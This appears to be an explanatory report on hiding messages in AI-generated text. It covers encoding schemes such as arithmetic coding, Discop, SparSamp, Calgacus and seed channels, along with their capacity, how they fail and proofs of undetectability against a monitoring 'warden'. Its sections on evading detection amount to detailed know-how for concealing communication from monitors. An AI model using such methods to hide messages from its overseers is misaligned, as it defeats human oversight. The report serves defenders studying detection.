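# Hidden messages in AI-generated text: misuse by malicious actors, and what monitoring could catch

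## What hidden messages in text are, and who tries to read or stop them

Steganography is hiding a message so that an observer does not notice there is one. Herodotus describes a warning written on the wood beneath a tablet's wax, and spies have since used invisible ink, microdots and digital photographs. People can also hide messages in ordinary prose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this easier because they can produce any amount of fluent text and choose many of their words using random numbers. Anyone who controls those numbers can encode a message in the word choices.

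AI companies also put hidden patterns in text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company and several competitors are adding watermarks, patterns by which a provider can later recognise its model's text, to comply with a European Union rule in force since 2 August 2026. Hidden patterns in text are therefore becoming common, and anyone worried about spies, criminals or disinformation operators has to know which kinds are cause for concern.

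### The prisoners and their warden

Most of the vocabulary for hidden messages comes from a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, published in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated prison cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's agents carry every letter, and the warden reads it before delivery. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), if the warden finds anything encrypted, both prisoners go into solitary confinement. They therefore have to hide their plans in letters that look harmless.

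Researchers call the sender Alice, the receiver Bob and the warden Willie or Eve. An innocent letter is a cover text, which becomes a stego text once it carries hidden information. That information is the payload, measured in bits. Alice and Bob share a secret key, and nobody else can read the payload without it. Researchers conventionally assume that the warden knows the full method and lacks only the key. Cryptographers have worked on this assumption since 1883, because a scheme that depends on keeping its method secret tends not to last.

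*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding and recovering a message as three procedures. The first generates a key K. The second takes K, the secret message m and the history of the channel, and returns a stego text s. The third takes K, s and the same history, and returns m. When a language model writes the text, the history is the prompt, so in the usual set-up Bob, the receiver, needs the prompt too.

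Simmons had a real case in mind, in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. The host country would want to read every transmission, but Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed why reading was not enough. In his simplest example, the sender has two secret encryption keys, and a report encrypted under either one decrypts to the same correct text under the host's key. The receiver knows both secret keys and works out which one the sender used, which gives him one bit that the host never sees. That bit is in the choice of key, not in the wording. In prose too, a sender's choice between alternatives that the watcher treats as equivalent can carry information.

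How much a warden can do about this depends on whether he may alter the messages. A passive warden examines every message and, as defined in *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013), intervenes only when he is suspicious. An active warden alters every message, suspicious or not. American postal censors worked this way in the Second World War. Anderson reports in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that they deleted lovers' X's, shifted the hands of watches and rephrased telegrams. One censor supposedly changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and received a reply asking whether father was "dead or deceased".

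A warden can also forge messages. In 1586 the English secret police, having broken the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots, added a forged postscript to one of her letters asking for the names of six conspirators. Anderson and Petitcolas note that this led to the men's arrest. Simmons's warden let the prisoners correspond because he hoped to do something similar.

### One post in four versions

People often confuse encryption, steganography, watermarking and agreed code words. A made-up example helps to distinguish them. Suppose Alice posts a few lines on her public account.

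| Version | What readers see | Where the secret sits |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | kW9f Tz2q 07Lx bVn4 … | In the characters, which nobody without the key can read |
| Steganographic | Cold and overcast again today. A light breeze is blowing through the trees. I'll stay inside with a good book. | In Alice's choice of "overcast" over "grey", "light" over "gentle", "blowing" over "moving" and "inside" over "home" |
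| Watermarked | The same three sentences | In the same kind of word choices, which the provider's key has settled |
| Code words | The same three sentences | In an earlier agreement that "a good book" means the meeting is off |

The last three posts have exactly the same text. They differ in who holds a secret and what they want from it. Nobody can tell from the text alone which of the three they are reading, or whether it is just a person describing the weather.

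Encryption hides what a message says, but encrypted text is easy to recognise, and that alone can expose the people using it. Anderson and Petitcolas mention encrypted messages between a known drug smuggler and someone not yet under suspicion, which could lead police to suspect the second person even if they can't read the messages. A sender would normally encrypt a message before hiding it, so a defender who extracts a hidden payload should expect gibberish.

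Steganography and watermarking can use the same word choices, but they fail in different ways. Steganography fails as soon as the warden notices that Alice's text hides something. A provider can announce its watermark, as Anthropic did, and the watermark fails only when somebody makes it useless, for instance by removing it. Anderson and Petitcolas drew this distinction for copyright marks in music and film. The simplest kind is a zero-bit watermark, which indicates only whether a particular model was probably involved. Anthropic describes its own this way and says that nothing in it identifies a user. A multi-bit watermark also carries data, such as a number. According to one story, Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaks in the 1980s, had her ministers' word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, which would be an early example. A multi-bit watermark is already a small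 message, and whether outsiders could use a deployed watermark to send messages depends on the system.

Writers disagree about whether code words count as steganography. Kessler (2004), in an introduction for forensic examiners, includes them as "jargon codes". It makes sense for defenders to treat them separately, because detecting them requires different evidence. Hidden choices between "grey" and "overcast" may leave a statistical trace over a long enough text, but an agreed meaning for "a good book" leaves none, because the phrase is as likely as it would be in ordinary text.

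Strained content can give code words away. Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York, wrote letters to Buenos Aires in 1942 in which dolls stood for American warships. The FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman* recounts that wartime censors intercepted one letter because of its unusual contents. It described a "wonderful doll hospital" where the writer had left three "Old English dolls" for repairs, and mentioned fish nets and balloons. The bureau's cryptographers read the hospital as a shipyard and the dolls as three warships. Code words can convey only what the parties agreed on in advance, so Dickinson had to write awkward sentences to report anything else. To describe a torpedoed aircraft carrier, she wrote of a Siamese temple dancer "tore in the middle".

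### How a language model chooses its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it processes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, puts the vocabulary of a current model at about 250,000 tokens. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token i has the score lᵢ, its probability is

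pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

Next, the software uses a random number to pick a token in proportion to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Most chatbots are meant to vary their answers, and always picking the most probable token would tend to give the same answer to the same prompt.

How much choice this draw leaves varies enormously from one word to the next. After "the capital of Germany is", almost all the probability falls on "Berlin". When Raschka drew 10,000 times with that token at 99.9%, "Berlin" came up 9,997 times. After "the weather today is cold and", the draw is close to a coin toss between "gray" and "overcast".

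Entropy is the measure of this openness. For a single choice it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely words give exactly 1 bit. A choice at 90 to 10 gives about 0.47. For "Berlin" at 99.9%, with the remainder on one alternative, the result is about 0.01. A completely forced choice gives zero, and Alice can hide nothing there. Anthropic uses the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as an example: after the first word only one second word is right, so a watermark has nothing to work with either.

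Raschka also builds a 34-word weather report with seven places where either of two words would do, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possible versions. If all are equally likely, choosing one encodes seven bits, just enough to specify one basic ASCII character. A real model makes many smaller choices in between, so the example illustrates how bits are counted and doesn't estimate how much a text can hold.

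Readers see the words a model picks but not the random numbers used to pick them. An encrypted payload also looks random, so Alice can use its bits in place of those numbers. Bob can then recover the bits from the words by running the same model on the same prompt. A watermark also replaces the random number, but with one the provider computes from its own key and the preceding few words. Neither method requires the model to produce a word it would not otherwise have considered.

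### Three families of text channel

One crude way to hide a message in text doesn't require an AI model. Alice and Bob agree that a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1. If Alice posts three sentences about the weather with five, eight and seven words, Bob reads 101. To send 001 instead, she can delete one word from the first sentence.

Every text gives some string of zeros and ones under this rule, so finding 101 in a post doesn't prove that it contains a hidden message. If the bits spell out a sentence, the warden has caught Alice, but she can prevent that by encrypting her message first. Anderson describes a version with a key, in which a computer derives one secret bit from each sentence of a letter and beeps when the bit is wrong. This happens at about every other sentence, and Alice then rephrases it. A warden who knows the method but not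 the key cannot compute the bits.

The 148 methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed are more elaborate, but they sort quite well by what Alice changes.

A sender can hide a message by altering the characters instead of the wording. Zero-width characters are invisible, some letters from other alphabets look exactly like Latin ones, and extra spaces attract little attention. These channels are the easiest to defend against, because copying and pasting or converting the document can destroy them, and software that inspects the underlying character codes can find them. A suspicious character in Claude's text is also hard to explain away as a by-product of watermarking, because Anthropic's method adds no hidden characters.

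Alice can also edit an existing text by swapping synonyms, reordering clauses or paraphrasing sentences, with each choice carrying a little of the payload. These edits survive copying, but they can't carry much, because few words have a substitute that fits the context. They may also change how often a writer uses certain words. In Anderson's example, if Alice alternates between "can" and "is able" to suit her payload, she has to keep their frequencies roughly where they were, or the warden may detect the change. If she started from a published text, anyone who finds the original can compare the two.

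The sender can instead start with the hidden message and produce a text to fit it. The German embassy in Washington did this by hand in the First World War, in a telegram whose initial letters spelled out "Pershing sails from N.Y. June 1". The telegram reads like a string of clumsy headlines. Kessler also describes a website that turns a short message into fake junk mail. It hid "Meet at Main and Willard at 8:30" in several hundred words about getting rich quickly. Junk mail is a good disguise because people expect it to be badly written.

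Language models remove the need for that excuse. They can draw on their whole vocabulary at every step, which is why Yan and colleagues say they can hide much more data than editing can. But this method is fragile in a different way. In the usual scheme, Bob must have the same model and prompt as Alice. Even then, he may recover the wrong bits, because the same words can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Alice also needs an account where that kind of machine-written prose looks normal, which no algorithm can provide.

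### What a defender has to settle first

Before testing a text, it helps to identify who fills each role in the prisoners' problem, starting with the sender. When a person uses a company's chatbot, the company controls the random draw that picks each word and can see the prompts. A person who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider seeing its use, controls every draw. A defender who suspects that a text came from a model can conclude little from that until they know which of these situations applies.

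Kessler points out that steganography hides the message but not the fact that two parties are communicating, which limits Alice when she sends private letters. Public posts make that contact harder to see. Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* describes ten Russian spies, arrested by the FBI in June 2010, who had encoded messages in the pixels of images on publicly available websites, where the intended reader could download them like any other visitor. Anderson showed that Alice can even hide a message for someone she has never met if she knows their public key, although every possible recipient must then try to decrypt every message. A defender who finds no earlier contact between two people therefore cannot rule out a hidden channel between them.

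It matters who is watching because the possible watchers know different things. An AI provider may have the prompts but not know where the text went. A social platform has the posts, perhaps years of them from the same account, but can't see how the user wrote them. In Anderson's account, the warden's success depends on his model of what Alice would normally write, and the danger for her is that his model might be better than hers. A moderator who sees only one post has almost no basis for judging what its writer would normally write.

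Finally, watchers differ in what they are allowed to do. Wartime censors could open, delay and reword any message they chose. A company that carries messages it cannot decrypt is not even a passive warden, who can read messages but not change them, and an investigator may need grounds for suspicion before reading anything. These limits determine what the defender needs to know. A watcher who may only read must be able to tell stego text from cover text, but one who may reword everything can damage a payload without knowing whether it was there.

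## Estimating how much a hidden channel can carry

How much a text can hide depends mostly on how freely the model could have chosen its words, so a defender can estimate the limit and rule out some threats before knowing whether the text hides anything. For example, no method can fit a stolen document into a short chatbot reply, though such a reply can easily hold a date.

### Swapping random numbers for message bits

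Alice's message bits take the place of the random numbers that pick each token. She has to encrypt the message first, because ordinary text in binary has patterns that would skew the choice of tokens. In *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025) suggest a simple method in which Alice and Bob use their key to generate the same long string of random-looking bits, and Alice flips a message bit wherever that string has a 1.

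Suppose the model is describing the sky and has four candidates for the next word. Alice and Bob give each one a code.

| Next word | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 1/2 | 0 |
| overcast | 1/4 | 10 |
| dull | 1/8 | 110 |
| misty | 1/8 | 111 |

Alice reads her encrypted bits from the left until they match a code. No code is the beginning of another, so she always finds exactly one match. If her bits are 1100101110 and the same four candidates come up five times, she writes "dull" (110), "grey" (0), "overcast" (10), "misty" (111) and "grey" (0).

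A string of random bits starts with 0 half the time, so she writes "grey" half the time. It starts with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each. So each word appears exactly as often as it would if the software had drawn random numbers.

The average number of bits per word is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75,

which is also the entropy of the choice. A 256-bit message, enough for 32 characters of plain text or one encryption key, would need 256 / 1.75, or about 147 tokens.

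Bob runs the same model on the same prompt and gets the same four candidates with the same probabilities. He sees that Alice wrote "dull" and notes down 110. Then he adds "dull" to the text, runs the model again to get the next candidates, and repeats the process. At the end he decrypts the string with the key. A warden who has the model and the prompt can also recover the string, but an innocent text would produce a string that looks just as random.

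### When the probabilities are not so tidy

Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2, such as 1/2 or 1/8. Some early schemes used Huffman codes, which give likelier words shorter codes, as in the table above, but every code is at least one bit long. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which "coli" is almost certain to come next. The Huffman code for "coli" is 0, so a random payload selects it only half the time. The other half of the time, the text gets a word that the model would almost never have produced.

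Gaure and colleagues avoid this by splitting the candidates into two groups with nearly equal total probability. One message bit picks the group, and they keep splitting the chosen group in the same way until they can't find a fair split. If even the first split can't be made fair, as with "Berlin" at 99.9%, the software draws a token at random, and that token carries no message bits. Requiring more even splits leaves fewer traces, but such splits are harder to find, so the text carries less. Over 1,000 tokens, they could send about 0.9 bits per token with Llama-7B and 2.8 with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, with little risk of detection by their statistical test. With about a million tokens, the test showed slight irregularities for Llama even at 0.46 bits per token, so a sender who uses this method for a long time has to send fewer bits per token.

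Arithmetic coding wastes less because it treats the whole message as a single number. In Yan and Murawaki's example, the message is the 16-bit number 20,219, which lies in the range from 0 to 65,536. The model's first candidate token has a probability of 0.65, so it gets the first 65% of that range, up to 42,598.4. Since 20,219 falls in that part, Alice writes that token. She then divides the range from 0 to 42,598.4 among the candidates for the second token, again in proportion to their probabilities, and continues until the range contains only one whole number.

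Each token multiplies the width of the range by its own probability. For an n-bit message the starting width is 2ⁿ, so after tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T the width is

2ⁿ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

Alice has finished by the time this falls to 1, which happens when the sum of −log₂ pₜ over all the tokens reaches n. A token with probability 1/8 contributes 3 bits, as "dull" did, and a token with probability 1 contributes none. On average each token contributes the entropy H, so the message takes about n / H tokens. A defender who can estimate H can therefore estimate how much a text could carry without knowing much else about the scheme.

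### What successive schemes improved

Ziegler, Deng and Rush applied arithmetic coding to language models in 2019. When Yan and Murawaki tested it on GPT-2, it carried 5.86 bits per token, 99.8% of the entropy, so later methods could add almost no capacity. But arithmetic coding rounds the probabilities slightly, and most later work has tried to remove such distortions without losing too much capacity or speed.

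Yan and Murawaki compared the main schemes by hiding a random 128-bit message in 1,000 texts, each continuing ten words taken from the web. If a scheme also has a version that sorts the candidates first, the table lists the simple version before the sorted one.

| Scheme | Bits per token, GPT-2 | Bits per token, Llama-2-7b | Bits per second, Llama-2-7b | Keeps the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
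| Arithmetic coding (2019) | 5.86 | 3.53 | 104 | Nearly |
| Meteor (2021) | 4.17 / 4.77 | 2.42 / 2.89 | 99 / 50 | Nearly |
| Minimum entropy coupling (2023) | 4.16 | 2.48 | 10 | Yes |
| Discop (2023) | 2.31 / 5.58 | 1.50 / 3.33 | 128 / 26 | Yes |
| Sparse sampling (2025) | 5.74 | 3.38 | 326 | Yes |
| Range coding (2026) | 5.93 | 3.57 | 146 | Yes |

Meteor, by Kaptchuk and colleagues, scrambles the message afresh before every token, because reusing the same random bits across several tokens in a row can leave a detectable bias. But it treats each token separately and sends only the leading bits that all numbers in the token's range share, so more than a quarter of the entropy goes unused. Yan and Murawaki also measured more distortion in Meteor than in arithmetic coding, although both amounts were small.

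Minimum entropy coupling, which de Witt and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the distortion. It pairs possible messages with possible tokens so that every token keeps exactly its original probability and Bob learns as much as possible about the message from each one. The pairing takes so much computation that the scheme reached only 10 bits per second on Llama-2-7b, and it sometimes returns wrong bits.

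Ding and colleagues' Discop, from the same year, uses several copies of the model's probabilities, each shifted by a different amount. The message determines which copy Alice uses, and a random number she shares with Bob then picks the token. If two copies give the same token, Bob can't tell which she used, so she sends fewer bits at that step. With two copies shifted half the range apart, and two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the copies give different tokens only one time in five. The step therefore carries 0.2 bits on average, although its entropy is 0.47 bits. Discop's sorted version recovers most of this loss by turning each choice into a series of two-way choices, but it is much slower.

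Sparse sampling, or SparSamp, by Wang and colleagues, mostly solved the speed problem. It adds the message to the random number that picks the token, which takes very little extra computation. Two messages may lead to the same token, so SparSamp spaces out the numbers it allows and uses several tokens to tell the messages apart. The spacing leaves between 2 and 4% of the entropy unused.

Yan and Murawaki's own scheme goes back to using the single number and the narrowing range. Before each token, it shifts the number by a new pseudo-random amount, wrapping round to the start of the range if the number passes the end. Bob uses the key to undo the shifts in reverse order. The scheme uses nearly all the entropy. It was the fastest scheme on GPT-2, but SparSamp was faster on both larger models.

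The other scheme from 2026 lets Bob remain unsure of the message for longer. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026), both sides keep a list of up to about a million possible beginnings of the message. The key determines a token for each of them, drawn from the model's probabilities, and Alice writes the token for the true beginning. Bob crosses out every candidate with a different token. When the list gets too short, both sides split each surviving candidate into two, one extended by a 0 and the other by a 1. A 20-bit check string at the end identifies the right message. In tests with three chat models, the scheme used 98 to 99% of the available information and made no decoding errors in 1,000 samples.

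These improvements are useful, but the gains in capacity are small, and the choice of model affects capacity far more. With Llama3, Pang and Bai's scheme carried 0.67 bits per token and SparSamp carried 0.63. With Mistral, SparSamp carried slightly more per token, 0.81 against 0.79, although it used a smaller share of each text's information.

### How much text a message needs

Yan and Murawaki had their models continue freely from ten words of web text. Pang and Bai gave theirs the sort of instructions people give chatbots, which leads to much more predictable writing. Capacity was nearly nine times higher in Yan and Murawaki's setup.

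| Model and task | Bits per token | Tokens for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing web text | 5.93 | about 43 |
| Llama-2-7b, continuing web text | 3.57 | about 72 |
| Qwen2, following instructions | 1.60 | about 160 |
| Mistral, following instructions | 0.79 | about 320 |
| Llama3, following instructions | 0.67 | about 380 |

GPT-2 has a high capacity, but its text makes less sense. One of Yan and Murawaki's examples describes "sensors scanned at the bottom of the computer", and GPT-2 writes like this even without a payload. An account that posted such text would attract attention even if no one suspected a hidden message. For fluent replies from a chat model, half a bit to two bits per token is a more realistic planning figure. The chat models in these tests all had only about 7 billion parameters, so a defender who suspects a particular larger model should measure its entropy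 directly.

How much a hidden channel can carry also depends on the kind of text. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens at which one candidate held all the probability, leaving no real alternative. These tokens made up 3.9% of stories but 24.4% of computer code, which has many compulsory brackets and keywords, so code is a poor place to hide messages by this method.

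Editing an existing text hides less information, because few words have a suitable substitute. Alice's weather post has 20 words and four places where she chose between two alternatives, so it holds four bits, or 0.2 per word. Raschka's 34-word weather report has seven such places, which gives about the same rate. At that rate, a 256-bit message needs about 1,280 words. Both texts are constructed examples whose sentences were chosen to have plenty of substitutes, so an ordinary document might well carry fewer bits per word.

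These rates also limit how much data someone could steal this way. At roughly four characters per token, a 280-character post contains about 70 tokens. With the three chat models above, it would hold between 47 and 112 bits, or 6 to 14 characters of plain text, which is enough for a password, a short instruction or a pointer to something stored elsewhere. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits and would need between 5 and 12 million tokens, more text than most people write in a lifetime. An automated account could produce that much, but the volume alone would be conspicuous. Computing time is much less of an obstacle, since the better schemes hid more than 100 bits per second even with Llama-2-7b.

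### Hiding one text in another of the same length

A method called Calgacus may seem to conflict with these limits. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) used it to hide a paragraph attacking Julius Caesar inside a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. The method ran on a laptop using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and encoding and decoding took about five seconds each.

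The method replaces probabilities with ranks. Alice runs the model over her secret text and records each token's rank among the model's predictions. For "The current government has repeatedly failed", the ranks are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. She then gives the model a secret prompt about roast boar and picks its first-ranked token, its 69th, its 77th and so on, which produces "How lovely served with sweet roasted". Bob, who knows the prompt and has the same model, recovers the ranks and uses them to rebuild the secret text.

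Calgacus can hide a text in a cover text of the same length because ordinary prose is predictable. In an *Economist* article, about 40% of the tokens were the model's first choice, and a first choice fits almost anywhere. Each token of the secret text holds little information, so a cover text of the same length can carry it. In effect, Calgacus compresses and hides the secret in one step.

The method works less well when the model cannot predict the secret. Norelli and Bronstein tried a hash, a string of 32 random-looking letters and digits. Its ranks were all high, which forced unlikely words into the recipe and produced "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages years long lost". A sonnet in Romanesco, the dialect of Rome, also came out garbled, because Llama 3 models that dialect poorly. Chess moves and computer code worked.

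This makes Calgacus awkward for anyone who wants to encrypt the message first, since an encrypted message looks like a hash. Alice has to rely on Bob being the only other person who knows the prompt, though adding a random string makes it much harder to guess. Another weakness is that a token's rank doesn't show how probable the token is. After "Gaius Julius" the model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%, yet Alice will write it only if the secret calls for a first-ranked token at that point. Her text is therefore less probable on average than the one it hides. When Norelli and Bronstein hid each of three Reddit posts in 100 texts, the texts' probabilities stayed within the range of 1,000 genuine posts, so one text's low probability is weak evidence that it hides a message.

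### Messages in the seed

Alice can also send a message without changing how the software picks tokens. Computers usually get their random numbers from a program that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that only looks random. With the same model, prompt and settings, the same seed gives the same text. Mächtle and colleagues use the seed as the message. Alice encrypts 32 bits, enters them as the seed in llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models, and publishes the output.

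Bob has to work out which seed she used. Each token in her text corresponds to a slice of the range from which the program drew its random number. Bob's computer tries all 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, and discards any that produce a number outside the corresponding token's slice. After a few hundred tokens, normally only one seed is left.

Mächtle and colleagues tested six models using prompts that Bob knew and recovered the right seed from 84.5% of 750 texts, in an average of 34 seconds on one powerful graphics processor. They succeeded with 97.3% of English news stories but only 56.7% of computer code, because code has more predictable tokens, which fit almost any seed.

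Bob can recover the seed even without the prompt. He runs the model with an empty prompt and looks for the seed that matches most often, since none will match every time. Recovery was then nearly perfect at 600 to 800 tokens, again except for code, and an empty prompt worked as well as one that another AI model had reconstructed from the text. These results depend on favourable settings. Alice had to switch off top-p filtering, a common cut-off for unlikely tokens that sometimes makes the program skip a random draw. The temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, was 1.1. In a separate test across temperatures, recovery fell to between 42 and 46% at 0.7 and to zero at 0.1.

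This channel carries only 32 bits per text, regardless of length, so a 256-bit message would take eight texts. Each extra bit in the seed would double the number of seeds to search. Mächtle and colleagues suggest using the channel to point to an entry in a public dataset, choose from a short list of actions or set up a larger channel. The method is inconvenient for defenders because the sender needs no special software. Finding a text's seed also doesn't prove by itself that the text hides a message, because every text generated by llama.cpp has a seed, and an encrypted message looks like any other random number.

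### What stops a message from arriving

Researchers usually report capacity under conditions they control. Outside the laboratory, Bob has to reproduce every choice the model made, and Yan and colleagues note that the field still has no ready-to-use software for this.

The most persistent problem is that Alice sends text, not tokens, so Bob's software has to split the text into tokens again. If her model produced "Hell" and then "o", his software will probably read the single token "Hello". He then looks up the wrong range, and everything he decodes from there may be wrong. In Mächtle and colleagues' texts, which averaged between about 570 and 760 tokens, splitting the text again led to between one and four token differences on average. Of the six remedies Yan and colleagues compare, only SyncPool (2025) guarantees correct decoding without changing the model's probabilities. It groups tokens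 that could be confused and chooses between them using random numbers that Alice and Bob share, which requires more computation.

A single changed word can do similar damage. If an editor replaces "grey" with "gray", Bob's model sees a different text from Alice's and may give different probabilities for every later token. With Meteor or Discop, Bob still recovers the bits hidden before the change. With range coding, which hides the message as one number, he may lose all of it. Gaure and colleagues expect heavy rephrasing to destroy their channel but point to evidence that changing a small fraction of the tokens doesn't always destroy it. Alice can add redundancy to protect her message, but this leaves less room for the payload.

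Bob may fail to decode even an unaltered text if his hardware differs from Alice's. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny change in a probability can move a boundary past the number Bob is looking for. Yan and Murawaki describe this as a serious risk in real use. Matching seeds without the prompt tolerates these differences better, because Bob needs only the best match. Mächtle and colleagues generated texts for this method on one type of processor and decoded them on another.

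The text also has to be long enough to hold the whole payload. A chatbot may end its reply before the payload is complete, and with range coding, an incomplete message is unreadable. If the text instead stops as soon as the payload ends, it may break off mid-sentence.

Length is an even bigger obstacle for people who ask a chatbot to hide a message. They don't need access to the model's probabilities, but they depend on its ability to follow instructions. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked three commercial models to spell out a secret word with the first letters of every other sentence, so a five-letter word needs at least nine sentences. GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of 400 attempts and placed all the letters correctly in 17. Gemini 3.5 Flash placed them all correctly in 338. Even when the method works, it carries one letter per two sentences,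 and anyone who thinks to check the first letters can read the message.

Finally, Alice and Bob have to agree on several things beforehand. Most of these schemes require a shared key, the same model, the same settings and the same prompt, and range coding also requires them to fix the length of the message. With Anderson's public-key method, they wouldn't need to share a secret key, but they would still have to agree on the other things. In Pang and Bai's scheme, both of them need the model's full list of probabilities, which is easiest to get by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Their copies of the model must also match. Norelli and Bronstein warn that even a slightly different version would change the ranks and make the hidden text unreadable.

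## Judging a claim that hidden text is undetectable

Several schemes in the previous section come with a proof that nobody can detect them. Such a proof compares two sources of text, and it can be correct even if the person relying on it gets caught. To judge it, a defender needs to know what researchers mean by "secure" and what they assume about Alice's situation.

### Telling two sources of text apart

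Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees a text and has to decide whether it is a cover text or a stego text. If P_C(x) is the probability of a text x as a cover text and P_S(x) its probability as a stego text, the relative entropy of the two sources is

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

summed over all possible texts. It is measured in bits and is zero only when both sources produce every text equally often. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε. When ε is zero the scheme is perfectly secure, and no test can do better than guessing.

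Suppose a model would write "grey" nine times in ten and "overcast" once in ten. Alice carelessly writes "grey" for every 0 and "overcast" for every 1. Half of her encrypted bits are ones, so "overcast" turns up half the time. The relative entropy of that one choice is

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The warden can err by flagging an innocent text or by missing a stego text. If he must never flag an innocent text, then by Cachin's bound he misses at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the stego texts, which is about 93% for ε = 0.1. If he may flag one innocent text in a hundred, he still misses at least about 90% by the general form of the bound.

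This protection weakens as Alice sends more messages. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so 100 messages at 0.1 each come to 10. A warden who judges all 100 together could miss as few as 2^(−10) of senders like Alice, or about one in 1,000. The bound doesn't guarantee that he will do this well. But Cachin also uses Stein's lemma, a standard result showing that over a long series the best possible test improves at about this rate if Alice hides something in all of the messages or in none.

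Small biases therefore matter to anyone who writes a lot. A scheme might sort candidate words into two groups and let each message bit pick the group. If the model's probabilities split 55 to 45 and the bits split evenly, the relative entropy is about 0.007 bits per choice, which is negligible in a short post. If the model's probabilities split 50.5 to 49.5, it falls to about 0.00007, but a million such choices add up to 72 bits. This fits the slight irregularities that Gaure and colleagues found in their own scheme at about a million tokens.

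A claim that a message is undetectable is also different from a claim that nobody can read it. In an example from Cachin, every innocent message is a random string with an even number of ones. The sender, Alice, replaces the first bit with an encrypted bit and adjusts the last so that the number of ones is odd. A warden monitoring her messages learns nothing about what she said, but he can detect the hidden bit every time by counting the ones, even though she changed at most two bits.

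### A warden with limited computing power

Cachin's bound applies even to a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), proposed a definition closer to the one behind everyday encryption, which only has to resist realistic attackers. They describe it as a game. The warden first collects as much innocent traffic as he likes. Then he submits messages of his own choosing and receives texts in return. Either all of these texts hide his messages, or all of them are innocent texts of the same length, and he has to say which. His advantage is

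| Pr(he answers "hidden" when they are) − Pr(he answers "hidden" when they are not) |.

A warden's advantage ranges from zero for guessing to one for always being right. The scheme is secure if every warden with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the key length n grows.

This definition is weaker than perfect security, because a warden with unlimited time could try every key. But it lets Alice and Bob keep using one short key, whereas perfect secrecy requires a key as long as everything they will ever send. The definition is also usefully strict, because the warden sees many texts and chooses the hidden messages.

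Hopper and colleagues proved that a scheme much like Anderson's beeping computer meets this standard. Alice draws innocent samples until a keyed function of one gives the bit she needs. Anyone who could tell the result from innocent traffic could also tell the function's output from random numbers, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* showed that such schemes are possible only if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist and Alice can sample innocent traffic.

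The first condition worries few people, because most of modern cryptography depends on it. The second is much harder to meet, and Hopper and colleagues called it the weakest point of all their constructions. Samples written by a person may not be independent, because the writer remembers one version of a sentence while writing the next. Alice can restart a language model from the same point as often as she likes, but that solves the sampling problem only if innocent traffic looks like the model's output.

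### Which schemes are perfectly secure

De Witt and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly which schemes meet Cachin's standard of zero. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their theorem: an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a table that assigns a probability to every pair of an encrypted message and a text. The rows have to add up to the probabilities of the messages, and the columns to the probabilities of the texts. For one encrypted bit and the choice between "grey" and "overcast", it could look like this:

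| | "grey" | "overcast" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

When the bit is 0, Alice always writes "grey". When it is 1, she writes "overcast" one time in five and "grey" otherwise. The warden sees "grey" 90% of the time, exactly as often as in the model's ordinary output. If Bob reads "overcast", he knows that the bit was 1, but "grey" leaves him almost as unsure as before, so he learns only about 0.11 bits on average.

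Many tables have the right totals. If both "grey" cells held 0.45 and both "overcast" cells held 0.05, Alice would be just as safe, but Bob would learn nothing. According to a second theorem, Bob learns the most from a perfectly secure scheme when it uses a minimum entropy coupling, which concentrates the probability in the table as much as the totals allow.

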